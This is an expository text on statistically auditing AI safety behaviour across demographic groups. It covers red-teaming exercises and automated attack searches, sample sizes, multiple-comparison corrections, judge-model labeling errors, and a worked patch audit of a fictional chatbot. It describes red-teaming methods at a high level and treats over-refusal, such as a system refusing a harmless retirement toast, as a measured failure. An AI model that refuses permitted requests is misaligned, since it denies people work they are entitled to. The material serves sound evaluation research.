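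Two annotators then rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their decisions. For attacks on a demographic group, the annotators usually belonged to that group. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating.

STAR's instructions steered people toward the intended subjects. In samples of just under 4,000 conversations from each exercise, a cluster about gender and racial bias contained 1,013 conversations from STAR, 140 from an earlier exercise by Anthropic, and 45 from a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference. This comparison covers only subject matter, so it doesn't show that STAR found more serious failures.

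Weidinger and colleagues found no significant differences between single races or between single genders. But adding combinations of race and gender to their statistical model improved it significantly for both hate speech (p = 0.004) and stereotypes (p = 0.016). The tested model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of color than about White men, a difference that testing race and gender only separately would have missed.

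Part of the difference could come from the annotators, because members of each group mostly judged the attacks on their own group. If women of color applied a stricter standard than White men, the model would appear to treat women of color worse even if its responses were equally bad for both groups. The red teamers also wrote their own messages, so conversations about different groups were not counterfactual pairs.

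Human testing on this scale takes a lot of time. STAR took 3,236 hours of participants' time, or about 23 minutes per conversation. At that pace, one conversation for each of the 17,280 cells would take around 6,700 hours. Weidinger and colleagues limited the number of demographic combinations because the sample needed for reliable results on every combination of two parameters grows with the product of the number of values each parameter has.

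### Automated searches

Programs can look for failures more cheaply, but *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a search that rewards only harmful responses may keep finding the same kind of failure. Rainbow Teaming, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes, avoids this by sorting prompts into a grid whose axes can be features such as risk category and request style. The program stores successful prompts by cell, so a success in one cell doesn't displace results from another.

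The search preserves variety only along the axes its designers choose. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) uses risk categories and styles but not target groups, so it could fill every cell with attacks on women and none on men. An auditor could add target group as an axis and allow the same number of attempts for each group.

*Incremental Speciation* groups prompts by the similarity of their text instead of using a fixed grid. This might reveal kinds of failure that nobody had listed, but prompts that differ only in the target's name could end up in the same group.

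Neither approach measures how often a system fails, because the search selects prompts that cause failures. If it finds a failure for 11 of 12 target groups, the system is vulnerable for those 11, but its failure rates for them could range from 1 to 90 percent. Auditors can use the results to choose situations for a fixed test, then run each situation with every group.

### Missing groups, judges and harmless controls

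A legal list of protected characteristics can help auditors find missing groups. For example, HateCheck's definition of hate speech covers age, pregnancy and family status, but none of the seven groups it tests represents these characteristics. Local knowledge can reveal other omissions. Weidinger and colleagues suggest replacing race with caste where caste is the more relevant division.

Organizations that deal with abuse know about cases that researchers may not. To design the HateCheck tests, Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American nonprofits, most of whom had experienced online hate. Several worried that filters would block people who quote hateful remarks to condemn them, so the researchers added tests for this. One interviewee, a Black woman, described abuse that was both racial and gendered, a combination that HateCheck does not cover.

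Auditors should also read users' complaints and leave part of the budget for testers to choose their own targets. Groups found this way can be added to the next version of the grid. The grid should also include men and other groups that face less discrimination, since an audit without them can't show whether a patch for women also covers men.

Native speakers should write the cases or at least revise them. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) reports that native-speaking experts wrote Multilingual HateCheck's 36,582 cases by hand. Belonging to the target group may matter less for writing attacks than for judging the responses. In STAR, red teamers got the model to break the assigned rule in 26 percent of conversations when they targeted their own group and 29 percent when they targeted another, a difference that was not statistically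 significant.

Group membership made more difference among annotators. Members of the target group judged that the model broke the rule in 45 percent of cases, compared with about 39 percent for outsiders. The gap was wider for hate speech (50 versus 41 percent) and not significant for stereotypes. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders were more likely to excuse a response because it included a refusal or disclaimer. An audit judged only by outsiders could therefore undercount partial refusals that still do harm.

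It is probably best to have members of each target group judge the cases about their group, and one mixed panel judge every case. The members' ratings would pick up harms that outsiders miss, and the panel's ratings would allow a fair comparison between groups. Recruiting the members can be difficult. Only about 1 percent of STAR's 313 participants were 65 or older, which is roughly three people, and all of them lived in the United States.

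Developers in Europe may need to process sensitive personal data to run such an audit. Cuatrecasas notes that the 2026 regulation gives them a legal basis to do so when it is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, subject to safeguards.

Each harmful case also needs a harmless control about the same group, in the same language and medium, to reveal over-refusal. Eleven of HateCheck's 29 tests serve this purpose. Their sentences resemble hateful ones but praise a group, deny a hateful claim or condemn someone else's hateful statement. Perspective correctly allowed only 15.6 percent of the sentences that quoted hate to denounce it. In an audit of image editing, the control for a request to undress a woman could be a request to change the color of her coat. Adding one control for each of the 960 harmful requests would bring the plan to 1,920 requests.

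## Sample size, multiple comparisons and labeling errors

Detecting a refusal gap of 5 percentage points between two groups can take about 470 counterfactual pairs, and comparing 16 groups with one another can take more than twice as many. On similar assumptions, the 80 situations per group in the plan above would reliably reveal only gaps of about 12 points or more. A larger sample can't fix labeling errors. If a judge model mislabels responses about one group more often than responses about another, the audit can show a gap where none exists.

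### What the auditor is estimating

Before choosing a sample size, the auditor has to define the gap. One workable definition covers a particular kind of harmful request, sent to a particular product during a particular period:

gap = average over templates of (probability that the system refuses the version about group A − probability that it refuses the version about group B)

Gaps in harmful compliance and over-refusal can have the same form, but the auditor should name one measure as the main result before seeing any data. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to report whichever measure shows the largest gap.

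The average is taken over templates, so the template is the unit of analysis. Sending the same request ten times shows how consistently the system answers it, but covers only one situation. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, apply this rule in a protocol for testing how models treat regional and religious groups in Iraq. Their refusal test uses pairs of harmless requests, so it measures gaps in over-refusal. They published their hypotheses, sample sizes and exclusion rules before testing any model, which makes it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the results.

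In their review of a first batch of templates, all three refusal pairs had the same theme, an outsider asking about a community's internal disputes. Five hundred such pairs would measure the gap precisely, but only for that theme.

### McNemar's test and the number of pairs

Suppose an auditor sends 400 counterfactual pairs to a system and gets these results:

| | System refuses version B | System does not refuse version B |
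|---|---|---|
| System refuses version A | 300 | 40 |
| System does not refuse version A | 20 | 40 |

Across 400 pairs of requests, the system refused 340 about group A (85 percent) and 320 about group B (80 percent). It treated both versions alike in 340 pairs. In the other 60, it refused only the group A version 40 times and only the group B version 20 times. McNemar's test uses only these 60 pairs. If the group made no difference, each would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3 percent of the time. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of 0.06, so the gap would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

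The number of pairs an auditor needs depends on the gap, g, and on the share of pairs with different outcomes, D:

n = (1.96 × √D + 0.842 × √(D − g²))² / g²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level. The value 0.842 corresponds to 80 percent power, meaning that the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of size g. With refusal rates of 85 and 80 percent and different outcomes in 15 percent of pairs, the result is:

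(1.96 × √0.15 + 0.842 × √0.1475)² / 0.05² ≈ 469 pairs

Without pairing, the auditor would need:

(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 903 prompts per group

Pairing therefore cuts the total from about 1,806 requests to 938. The reduction is larger when outcomes rarely differ within pairs. If they differed in only 7 percent of pairs, about 218 pairs would be enough. At 29 percent, the auditor would need about 909 pairs, and pairing would not reduce the total, because unrelated responses with these refusal rates would differ just as often. The auditor can estimate D from a small pilot.

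Alseelawi and Aljumaily originally planned 30 refusal pairs, but raised the number to 50 after calculating the power. Their power table gives the most even split among the disagreeing pairs that the test could detect with 80 percent power. The last column here converts each split into a refusal gap:

| Disagreeing pairs out of 50 | Most even detectable split | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96:4 | 11 points |
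| 9 | 91:9 | 15 points |
| 12 | 87:13 | 18 points |
| 15 | 84:16 | 20 points |
| 20 | 80:20 | 24 points |
| 25 | 77:23 | 27 points |

With five or fewer disagreeing pairs, the test can't reach significance at the 5 percent level, even if all of them favor the same group (2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.06). At the 30 percent disagreement rate the researchers assume, 50 pairs are enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more.

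The actual power will probably be even lower. The table's figures are for a single test at the 5 percent level, but the protocol corrects for testing several models and social divisions and requires a significant result in each of two runs. The team had also written only 16 of the 50 refusal pairs when it published the protocol. Alseelawi and Aljumaily acknowledge the test's limits and describe it as a detector of strong asymmetries.

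### Repeated requests and shared templates

Testing each request only once can make a system look more reliable than it is. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, repeatedly sent GPT-4o mini 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They estimated a 90 percent probability that, for at least one prompt, the model's refusal rate was below 2 percent. A single run would record one failure for such a prompt, and a reader couldn't tell whether the model failed on it almost every time or only occasionally.

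Their method estimates a separate refusal probability for each prompt and updates the estimate after every response. If all refusal rates are equally plausible beforehand, then after k refusals in n attempts the probability follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. After ten refusals in ten attempts, the chance that the true rate exceeds 95 percent is only 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43 percent.

For estimating an average gap with a fixed number of requests, adding new templates is usually better than repeating existing ones. Suppose that randomness in the responses accounts for two thirds of the variance in the pair differences, and real variation between templates accounts for the rest. Sending every pair three times reduces the variance to 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9 of its original value, which is as good as having 1.8 times as many pairs. Using the same number of requests on new templates would provide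 three times as many pairs.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan to send each request three times and record the majority outcome. This is reasonable for needless refusals, but it would hide harmful compliance. If a system complies with a harmful request 10 percent of the time, the majority of three responses will be harmful only 2.8 percent of the time. A better method is to average the repeats and calculate one difference between groups for each template. The auditor can then test the gap by randomly reversing the signs of these differences many times and counting how often their average is at least as far from zero as the observed gap.

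Kher and colleagues also choose to repeat the prompt for which another response would reduce the uncertainty most. On JailbreakBench, this saved 54 to 84 percent of the budget when they counted prompts with refusal rates above a threshold of 80 percent or lower, but little at a threshold of 95 percent. When comparing two systems, they send each prompt to both equally often, because unequal allocation could itself create a difference. An auditor should likewise send the two versions of a template equally often.

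Pairs built from one template also tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than independent pairs. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of pairs per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. For the part of their protocol that compares the quality of responses, Alseelawi and Aljumaily assume two pairs per template and a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is then 1.3, so 100 pairs provide about as much information as 77 independent ones. With ten pairs per template and the same correlation, the design effect would be 3.7, and the example that needed 469 pairs would need about 1,735. Confidence intervals should also account for this correlation, which an auditor can do by resampling whole templates rather than single responses.

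### Comparing many groups

Sixteen groups form 120 pairs. If a system treated all groups alike, testing every pair at the 5 percent level would produce six false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, here 0.05/120 ≈ 0.0004. This changes 1.96 to about 3.53 in the sample-size formula and raises the required number of templates from 469 to about 1,140. Each template needs a version for every group, so the audit would involve more than 18,000 requests.

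If the auditor only compares the publicized group with each of the other 15, a smaller sample of about 850 templates is enough.

Two other corrections are less strict. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Like Bonferroni, it limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5 percent, but it never finds fewer gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. It finds the largest rank r whose p-value is at most 0.05 × r/m, then reports that gap and all those with smaller p-values. This example has five comparisons:

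| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Gaps reported** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

Holm's method suits a few claims that the auditor will defend individually, such as a claim that a system protects men less than women. If the auditor is instead giving a developer a longer list of suspected gaps to investigate, a few false alarms do little harm, and Benjamini-Hochberg is a better fit. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways, and comparisons that share groups may not meet that condition.

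Searching many subgroups without correcting for multiple comparisons produces striking but false patterns. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, studied where Claude Haiku 4.5 made errors on benchmark questions. They did not examine demographic groups, but the statistical problem is the same. In one test with 115 questions about documents, they compared error rates for 34 yes-or-no properties, such as whether the document was longer than usual. They searched about half of the questions for patterns and used the rest to check the patterns they found.

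In the searched half, 20 of the 34 properties had a gap of at least 10 points, but none passed the full procedure. The one property that reached the final check had a gap of 36 points in the searched half and 5 points in the other half. Chance could explain most of the 20. If a property divides about 55 questions evenly and the model gets half of them wrong, a gap of 10 points or more will appear by chance nearly half the time, which would be about 16 of the 34 properties.

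The researchers estimated the role of chance with decoys, which are copies of the properties with their yes-or-no labels shuffled among the questions. Any gap for a decoy is accidental. For a given cutoff, the estimated share of false patterns is:

(real properties / decoys) × decoys above the cutoff / real properties above the cutoff

Suppose an auditor examines 40 subgroups and creates 100 decoys. At a cutoff of 10 points, 20 subgroups and 30 decoys pass, so the estimated share of false positives among the passing subgroups is (40/100) × 30/20 = 60 percent. At 25 points, four subgroups and one decoy pass, and the share falls to 10 percent.

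Decoys make the danger of false patterns easy to see, but they did not outperform the standard Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In simulations based on the same benchmark with no real patterns, the decoy method selected at least one false pattern 23.0 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for Benjamini-Hochberg at a 10 percent limit. Checking the patterns on the remaining questions cut these rates to 8.5 and 1.4 percent. An auditor who can calculate valid p-values should use the standard correction and then confirm any surprising gap with new templates.

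The drawback is that small audits miss real gaps. When Repantis and colleagues simulated a true difference of 10 points, their procedure confirmed it less than 4 percent of the time.

The number of comparisons also affects how to read a published ranking. The English part of MiJaBench tests 14 models on 13 groups, giving 182 results. In about 31 percent of them, Brito and colleagues could not distinguish the group's protection from the model's average. They also report that no group switched between above and below average in 1,000 resamples, which is hard to reconcile with intervals that include zero. The groups at the top and bottom clearly differ, but the order of those in the middle means little.

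### Small groups and rare failures

Some groups will have few requests, for instance because native speakers are scarce. Their results will then be among the highest and lowest partly by chance. Partial pooling moves each group's estimate toward the overall average, and moves it further when the group has less data:

estimate = overall rate + w × (group's rate − overall rate)

w = V / (V + s²)

V is the real variance between groups, which the auditor estimates from all the groups, and s² is the sampling variance of the group's own rate. Suppose the overall refusal rate is 80 percent and groups typically differ from it by 5 points. If a system refused 60 percent of 20 requests about a group, w would be about 0.24 and the estimated rate 75 percent. If it refused 60 percent of 400 requests, w would be about 0.86 and the estimated rate 63 percent.

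Pooled estimates are more accurate on average, but they can make a small, badly protected group look normal. The auditor should publish the raw counts beside them and treat a low raw rate as a reason to collect more data.

Rare failures need large samples even without a comparison. Suppose a system produces no harmful response in 300 independent tests. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence solves:

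(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

If an auditor runs 300 independent tests and finds no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1 percent. The limit is roughly 3/n for n clean tests, so the auditor would need about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1 percent. If the 300 tests were 30 templates sent ten times each, and each template always produced the same outcome, the auditor would effectively have only 30 tests and the limit would be almost 10 percent.

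A reported failure rate of zero can look more certain than it is. Al Hasan and Biswas report a harmful compliance rate of 0.00 ± 0.00 percent for several models on OR-Bench. Their intervals for other models imply that the test used about 655 toxic prompts, so a model with a true rate of nearly 0.5 percent could still have scored zero. Two groups with no observed failures could likewise have true failure rates that differ severalfold.

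### When the gap is not significant

A nonsignificant gap may mean that the groups fare equally or that the sample was too small to detect a difference. For example, in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt a published classifier that flags harmful TikTok clips and compared its errors by language on 790 clips. The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless clips with no identifiable language (16.7 percent) and 4 of 46 in English (8.7 percent). The 8-percentage-point difference had a p-value of 0.59.

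Subasi and Chudziak used a simulation to estimate that this comparison had about 11 percent power. That estimate assumes the observed gap is the true one, so it adds little to the p-value. More usefully, they also calculated that the test would have reached 80 percent power only if the gap were at least roughly 36 to 41 points. The result is compatible with both equal treatment and a large disparity.

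Subasi and Chudziak did find a disparity earlier in the system, where they could use all the clips. The classifier read only the first 64 word pieces of each clip's text, which preserved a median of 57.4 percent of the text for Vietnamese clips and 76.2 percent for English ones. They did not show that the lost text changed any decision, but this disparity is a good reason not to treat the nonsignificant result as evidence of fairness. Auditors with access to a safety filter's scores could likewise compare the scores of different groups, because a score contains more information than a decision to block or allow.

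To support a claim of equality, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. At the 5 percent level, this amounts to checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. These examples use a margin of 5 points and assume different outcomes in 15 percent of pairs:

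| Pairs | Observed gap | 90% confidence interval | Significant gap? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 point | −5.4 to 7.4 points | No | Not established |
| 400 | 1 point | −2.2 to 4.2 points | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 2 points | 0.6 to 3.4 points | Yes | Yes |

With 100 pairs, the auditor can't conclude either that the groups differ or that they are equal. A sample of 2,000 pairs is enough to show a real gap, but the gap is smaller than the minimum the auditor chose to treat as important.

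Showing equivalence takes at least as much data as finding a gap. For 80 percent power, it requires about 514 pairs if the true gap is zero and about 1,030 if the true gap is 2 points, which is closer to the margin. The margin also has to suit the measure. Five points may be reasonable for refusal rates around 80 percent, but it is far too wide for harmful compliance, where rates of 0.1 and 4 percent would count as equivalent.

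### How labeling errors create a gap

All these calculations assume correct labels. A judge model's sensitivity is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals, and its specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly labels as something else. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship between the true rate and the observed one:

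observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a system refuses exactly 80 percent of harmful requests in both English and Hausa. The judge's sensitivity is 98 percent in both languages, but its specificity is 95 percent in English and 80 percent in Hausa, perhaps because it mistakes confused answers for refusals. The observed rates are:

English: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 79.4 percent

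Hausa: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 82.4 percent

The audit would report 3 points more protection in Hausa even though there was no difference. A larger sample would only make this false gap more statistically significant.

If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, solving the equation for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

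For Hausa, this gives (0.824 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.98 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.80, which is the correct rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is near zero. With 70 percent sensitivity and 50 percent specificity, for example, it would multiply any sampling error in the observed rate by five.

The auditor also has to measure the error rates separately for each language or group. Applying the average specificity of 87.5 percent to both languages would give corrected rates of 78.2 percent in English and 81.8 percent in Hausa, increasing the false gap from 3.0 to 3.5 points.

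How closely LLM judges match human labels varies between languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that judge and human labels differed by more than 5 percent in six of ten languages. For *IndicSafe* (2026), researchers used GPT-4o to label responses in 12 South Asian languages and had bilingual people check 5 percent of them. Agreement was only about 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Explicit refusals are easier to recognize. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found fairly stable agreement about refusals of violent requests, but weak agreement about qualities such as cultural sensitivity.

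Measuring a judge's specificity takes many human labels because only non-refusals count toward it. If people label 200 random responses and 80 percent are refusals, only 40 are left for estimating specificity. At a true specificity of 80 percent, the standard error is about 6 points, which alone adds about 1.6 points of uncertainty to the corrected refusal rate. Auditors can have people label extra responses that the judge classified as non-refusals, as long as they weight the results to match the full sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the human labels that shortens the confidence interval.

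The interval should include both sources of uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, shows one way to do this. The researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity and applying the correction. An auditor could do the same by resampling templates instead of papers.

Labeling errors that affect both groups equally are also a problem, because they create disagreements within pairs and shrink the apparent gap. If the judge mislabels a random 3 percent of responses, the earlier example requires about 675 pairs instead of 469.

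### How accurate the labels were in three studies

Three of the main studies of target groups checked their labels against human judgments, but in such different ways that the headline figures aren't comparable:

| Study | Who labeled the responses | Human check | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khorramrouz and Levy | A keyword search, then each model labeled its own remaining responses | 500 random responses, two annotators | 91.8% and 92.4% |
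| Brito and colleagues (MiJaBench) | Majority vote of three models | 2,112 selected responses, three experts | 91.3% in English, 89.6% in Portuguese |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Llama-3.3-70B, with Qwen-2.5-32B for comparison | 50 responses, one of the researchers | 94% for Llama, 82% for Qwen |

About 85 percent of the responses in Khorramrouz and Levy's sample were refusals, so a judge that labeled every response a refusal would have been about 85 percent accurate. Brito and colleagues chose equal numbers of apparent refusals and successful attacks, so their 91.3 percent is more impressive, because the same judge would have scored only around 50 percent on their sample.

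Khorramrouz and Levy also report an F1 score for each kind of response, which combines the share of cases found with the share of labels that were right. It was 98.4 percent for refusals, but only 52 to 58 percent for compliance and 53 to 55 percent for partial refusals. The published scores allow a reconstruction of the counts:

| Label | Automatic system | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
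| Refusal | 433 | 421 | 427 |
| Partial refusal | 48 | 25 | 27 |
| Compliance | 19 | 54 | 46 |

These counts reproduce the F1 and accuracy scores exactly, although they imply that the paper swaps precision and recall for partial refusals. The system found fewer than half as many fully compliant responses as the annotators did, mostly because it labeled many of them as partial refusals. The annotators also struggled with the distinction, agreeing on only 49 percent of partial refusals. Combining partial refusals with compliance brings the system's count much closer to the annotators' counts, with 67 responses compared with 79 and 73. This is another reason to treat harmful text with a disclaimer as harmful.

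The system recognized at least 99 percent of the true refusals, but it also mislabeled 13 of 79 other responses as refusals by the first annotator's standard, and 10 of 73 by the second's. Its specificity was therefore only about 84 to 86 percent. If specificity were 95 percent for one target group and 75 percent for another, labeling errors alone would create a gap of about 3 points between the groups at these refusal rates. Such errors probably don't explain the study's largest gaps, but the check does not break them down by group.

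The MiJaBench check has the same omission, though Brito and colleagues could easily fix it. Their sampling gave them 96 labeled responses per group in English, enough to detect a judge that was much worse for one group than for another. The judges' errors would be unlikely to produce deviations of 10 points or more unless they were very uneven across groups. A modest difference in accuracy could account for smaller deviations, such as the 3-point shortfall for women in English.

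Al Hasan and Biswas offer the most direct evidence that results depend on the choice of judge. Their two judges agreed almost perfectly about which models over-refused (r = 0.990) but much less about harmful compliance (r = 0.356). They disagreed mostly about responses with disclaimers or indirect help.

Their human check can't show which judge was right. It supposedly covered 50 cases in which the judges disagreed, drawn from XSTest, a set of matched safe and unsafe prompts. But the researcher agreed with Llama in 47 cases and with Qwen in 41, so the judges must have given the same label in at least 38 of the 50.

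Correction formulas help little when harmful compliance is this rare. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's rate on ToxiGen at 0.11 percent. A judge that wrongly flagged about one safe response in 900 could produce the same rate for a model that never failed. It is more practical for people to read every flagged response, about 140 for one judge and 1,400 for the other, and a random sample of the rest to find failures that both judges missed.

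## Auditing a policy before and after a patch

A refusal gap measured after a patch may have existed before it, so the measurement alone does not show that the patch caused the gap. An auditor has to send the same requests to the system with and without the patch to find out what it changed. Developers can do this fairly easily, but outsiders seldom can, because companies replace old versions and may suspend testers' accounts, and a test that could produce sexual images of children may itself be a crime.

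### What a baseline and controls add

Suppose that a month after a patch, a system refuses 95 percent of harmful requests about women and 45 percent of the same requests about men. Very different histories could lead to this 50-point gap:

| Women before the patch | Men before the patch | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45% | Nothing |
| 20% | 20% | Women gained more, which opened the gap |
| 80% | 10% | Men gained more, which narrowed the gap from 70 points |

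A baseline distinguishes these histories, but it doesn't prove that the patch was responsible. If the company also released a new model that week, the new model might refuse more of everything. The auditor therefore needs control requests from a policy area that the patch was not meant to affect, such as fraud, aimed at the same groups. A simple estimate of the patch's effect on each group is:

effect = change in the patched area − change in the control area

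If refusals rose from 20 to 95 percent for women and from 20 to 45 percent for men, while refusals of fraud requests rose by 10 points for both, subtracting those 10 points would give estimated effects of 65 and 15 points. This assumes that anything else that changed between the audits affected both policy areas equally. The patch may also have made the model more cautious about fraud, in which case the subtraction removes part of the patch's effect. The fraud control is therefore most informative when its refusal rate barely changes.

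The auditor also needs harmless requests about each group, to check that the patch didn't simply teach the system to avoid the subject.

A developer can avoid much of the guesswork in auditing a patch by running the same model with and without the new instruction or filter on the same day. Anthropic came close to this when it compared Claude Fable 5.1 on claude.ai with the same model without a system prompt. The effect of a patch made through training is harder to isolate, because the developer has to train a second copy of the model without the new examples.

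### How much of the gain transferred

If both groups start at 20 percent and the control area doesn't change, refusals rise by 75 points for women, the publicized group, and by 25 points for men. The transfer ratio compares the two gains:

transfer ratio = other group's gain / publicized group's gain = 25/75 ≈ 0.33

One third of the gain carried over to men. They are better protected than before, even though a 50-point gap has opened.

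The ratio is easy to misread when the groups start from different rates. In the next table, the refusal rate for women always rises from 20 to 95 percent, and only the results for men vary. The third column gives the share of earlier failures for men that the patch fixed, assuming for simplicity that every response other than a refusal was harmful. For women, this share is 75/80, or 94 percent.

| Men's refusal rate | Transfer ratio | Share of men's failures fixed | Gap after the patch |
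|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 45% | 0.33 | 31% | 50 points |
| 50% to 80% | 0.40 | 60% | 15 points |
| 80% to 95% | 0.20 | 75% | 0 points |

The transfer ratio is lowest where men end up as well protected as women, because men who start at 80 percent can gain at most 20 points, so their ratio can't exceed 0.27. The share of failures fixed allows for this ceiling, but it is also biased, because when a system already refuses 80 percent of requests, those that still get through are probably the hardest to recognize.

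If an auditor keeps only the templates that the old version failed for both groups, so that both start from zero, the audit can show a gain even if the system hasn't changed. A system that refuses each request at random half the time will refuse about half of its earlier failures on a second attempt, without any patch. The auditor would have to run the old version again on the selected templates and use the new results as the baseline.

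The ratio is also unreliable when the publicized group gained little. If women gained 4 points and men 3, each with a margin of error of 3 points, the ratio could be anywhere from 0 to 6. In that case, it is better to report only the two gains.

### A complete audit of a fictional chatbot

Tern is a fictional chatbot with a website and a phone app. Newspapers report that people have used it to write sexually humiliating stories about female colleagues, and its developer announces a patch. The developer's policy reads, "Tern does not write sexually degrading content about real people." Since this policy covers everyone, an auditor chooses equal refusal as the standard and tests requests about women, men, and women over 75. The requests present invented people as the user's colleagues. The developer agrees to keep the old version running for the audit.

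Before testing, the auditor publishes the analysis plan and the conditions for a pass. The patched version has to meet all of them on both the website and the app:

- Harmful compliance is below 5 percent for every group, even at the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval.
- Harmful compliance for each other group is within 3 points of the rate for women, across the whole 90 percent interval.
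- Over-refusal has risen by less than 5 points for every group, even at the upper end of the 95 percent interval.

The transfer ratio is not a condition, because a patch can have a perfect ratio of 1 and still leave everyone badly protected.

The auditor borrows two rules from Alseelawi and Aljumaily. The first is to record any departure from the plan in a public log, with its date, reason and effect. The second is to run the full test twice and count a gap as confirmed only if it is significant both times. Tern must also pass both times.

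The auditor's team writes 1,800 harmful templates, 1,800 harmless ones and 600 about fraud, then divides them at random into three equal sets. A second person reviews every template. When Alseelawi and Aljumaily reviewed their own first batch, 24 of 25 template groups failed at least one check. Prompts in three of the groups revealed what the test measured, for instance by asking the model for balanced wording.

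The auditor keeps the templates secret so that the developer can't train on them, but publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. Anyone who later receives the file can use the code to confirm that the auditor didn't replace awkward cases after seeing the results. The auditor needs three sets of templates because the developer's servers receive every request, so each set stops being secret once it is used.

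The first set has 1,400 templates. With three groups, two versions and two products, that makes 16,800 requests per run. The auditor sends them in random order so that an unannounced change during the week would affect all groups about equally. The rates of harmful compliance are nearly identical in the two runs:

| Target group | Website, before | Website, after | App, before | App, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
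| Women | 60% | 3% | 61% | 3% |
| Men | 62% | 29% | 63% | 57% |
| Women over 75 | 58% | 9% | 59% | 10% |

Refusal rates for fraud requests and harmless requests hardly change, so a general update or blanket caution is unlikely to explain the results. The transfer ratio for men, measured by the fall in harmful compliance, is 33/57 (0.58) on the website but only 6/58 (0.10) in the app. Women over 75 receive most of the benefit, but harmful compliance for them is still above the 5 percent limit, and Tern fails the audit.

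The auditor reports the counts for every group and product and notes that the audit covered only English text. The auditor can't tell why the app did worse, but the developer discovers that it added a new instruction only to the website, and that the new training examples for its safety filter all concerned young women.

The developer adds the instruction to the app and adds examples about men and older women to the filter's training data. For the retest, the auditor runs the second set of templates on both the original and the repaired version, since the new templates may be easier or harder than the old ones. Harmful compliance is now 2 or 3 percent for every group. However, Tern fails again because refusals of harmless requests about men have risen from 4 to 15 percent. For example, it refuses to write a toast for a male colleague's retirement.

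The developer then trains the filter on harmless examples about men. On the third set, over-refusal for men is 5 percent and harmful compliance is still low for every group, so Tern passes.

### Testing without the developer's help

Outsiders can usually access only the current product, which may change without notice. They can watch for changes by sending the same requests every day. With 50 requests and a refusal rate near 50 percent, the standard error is about 7 points, so a jump from 20 to 95 percent would be obvious but a change of 5 points would not.

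Anyone can keep an old copy of an openly available model. But if a product runs on the company's servers, an outsider's only dependable baseline is one collected before a scandal, when nobody knows which group the scandal will involve. Routine audits of many groups are therefore worthwhile even when nothing seems wrong.

Companies may also treat a tester as an abuser. VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* reports that researchers knew of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by the same researchers, proposes that companies offer legal protection to good-faith researchers who follow company rules for disclosing flaws, and that they exempt safety researchers' accounts from suspension.

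An account suspension can prevent an auditor from retesting a system after a patch. Boucher, an independent red teamer, said he could not check whether a flaw still existed. He feared that opening a second account would expose him to liability under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a U.S. law that restricts getting around technical access controls. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, the office has clarified that techniques used in research on AI trustworthiness do not violate the relevant section of the Act. This reduces the legal risk but doesn't require companies to restore suspended accounts.

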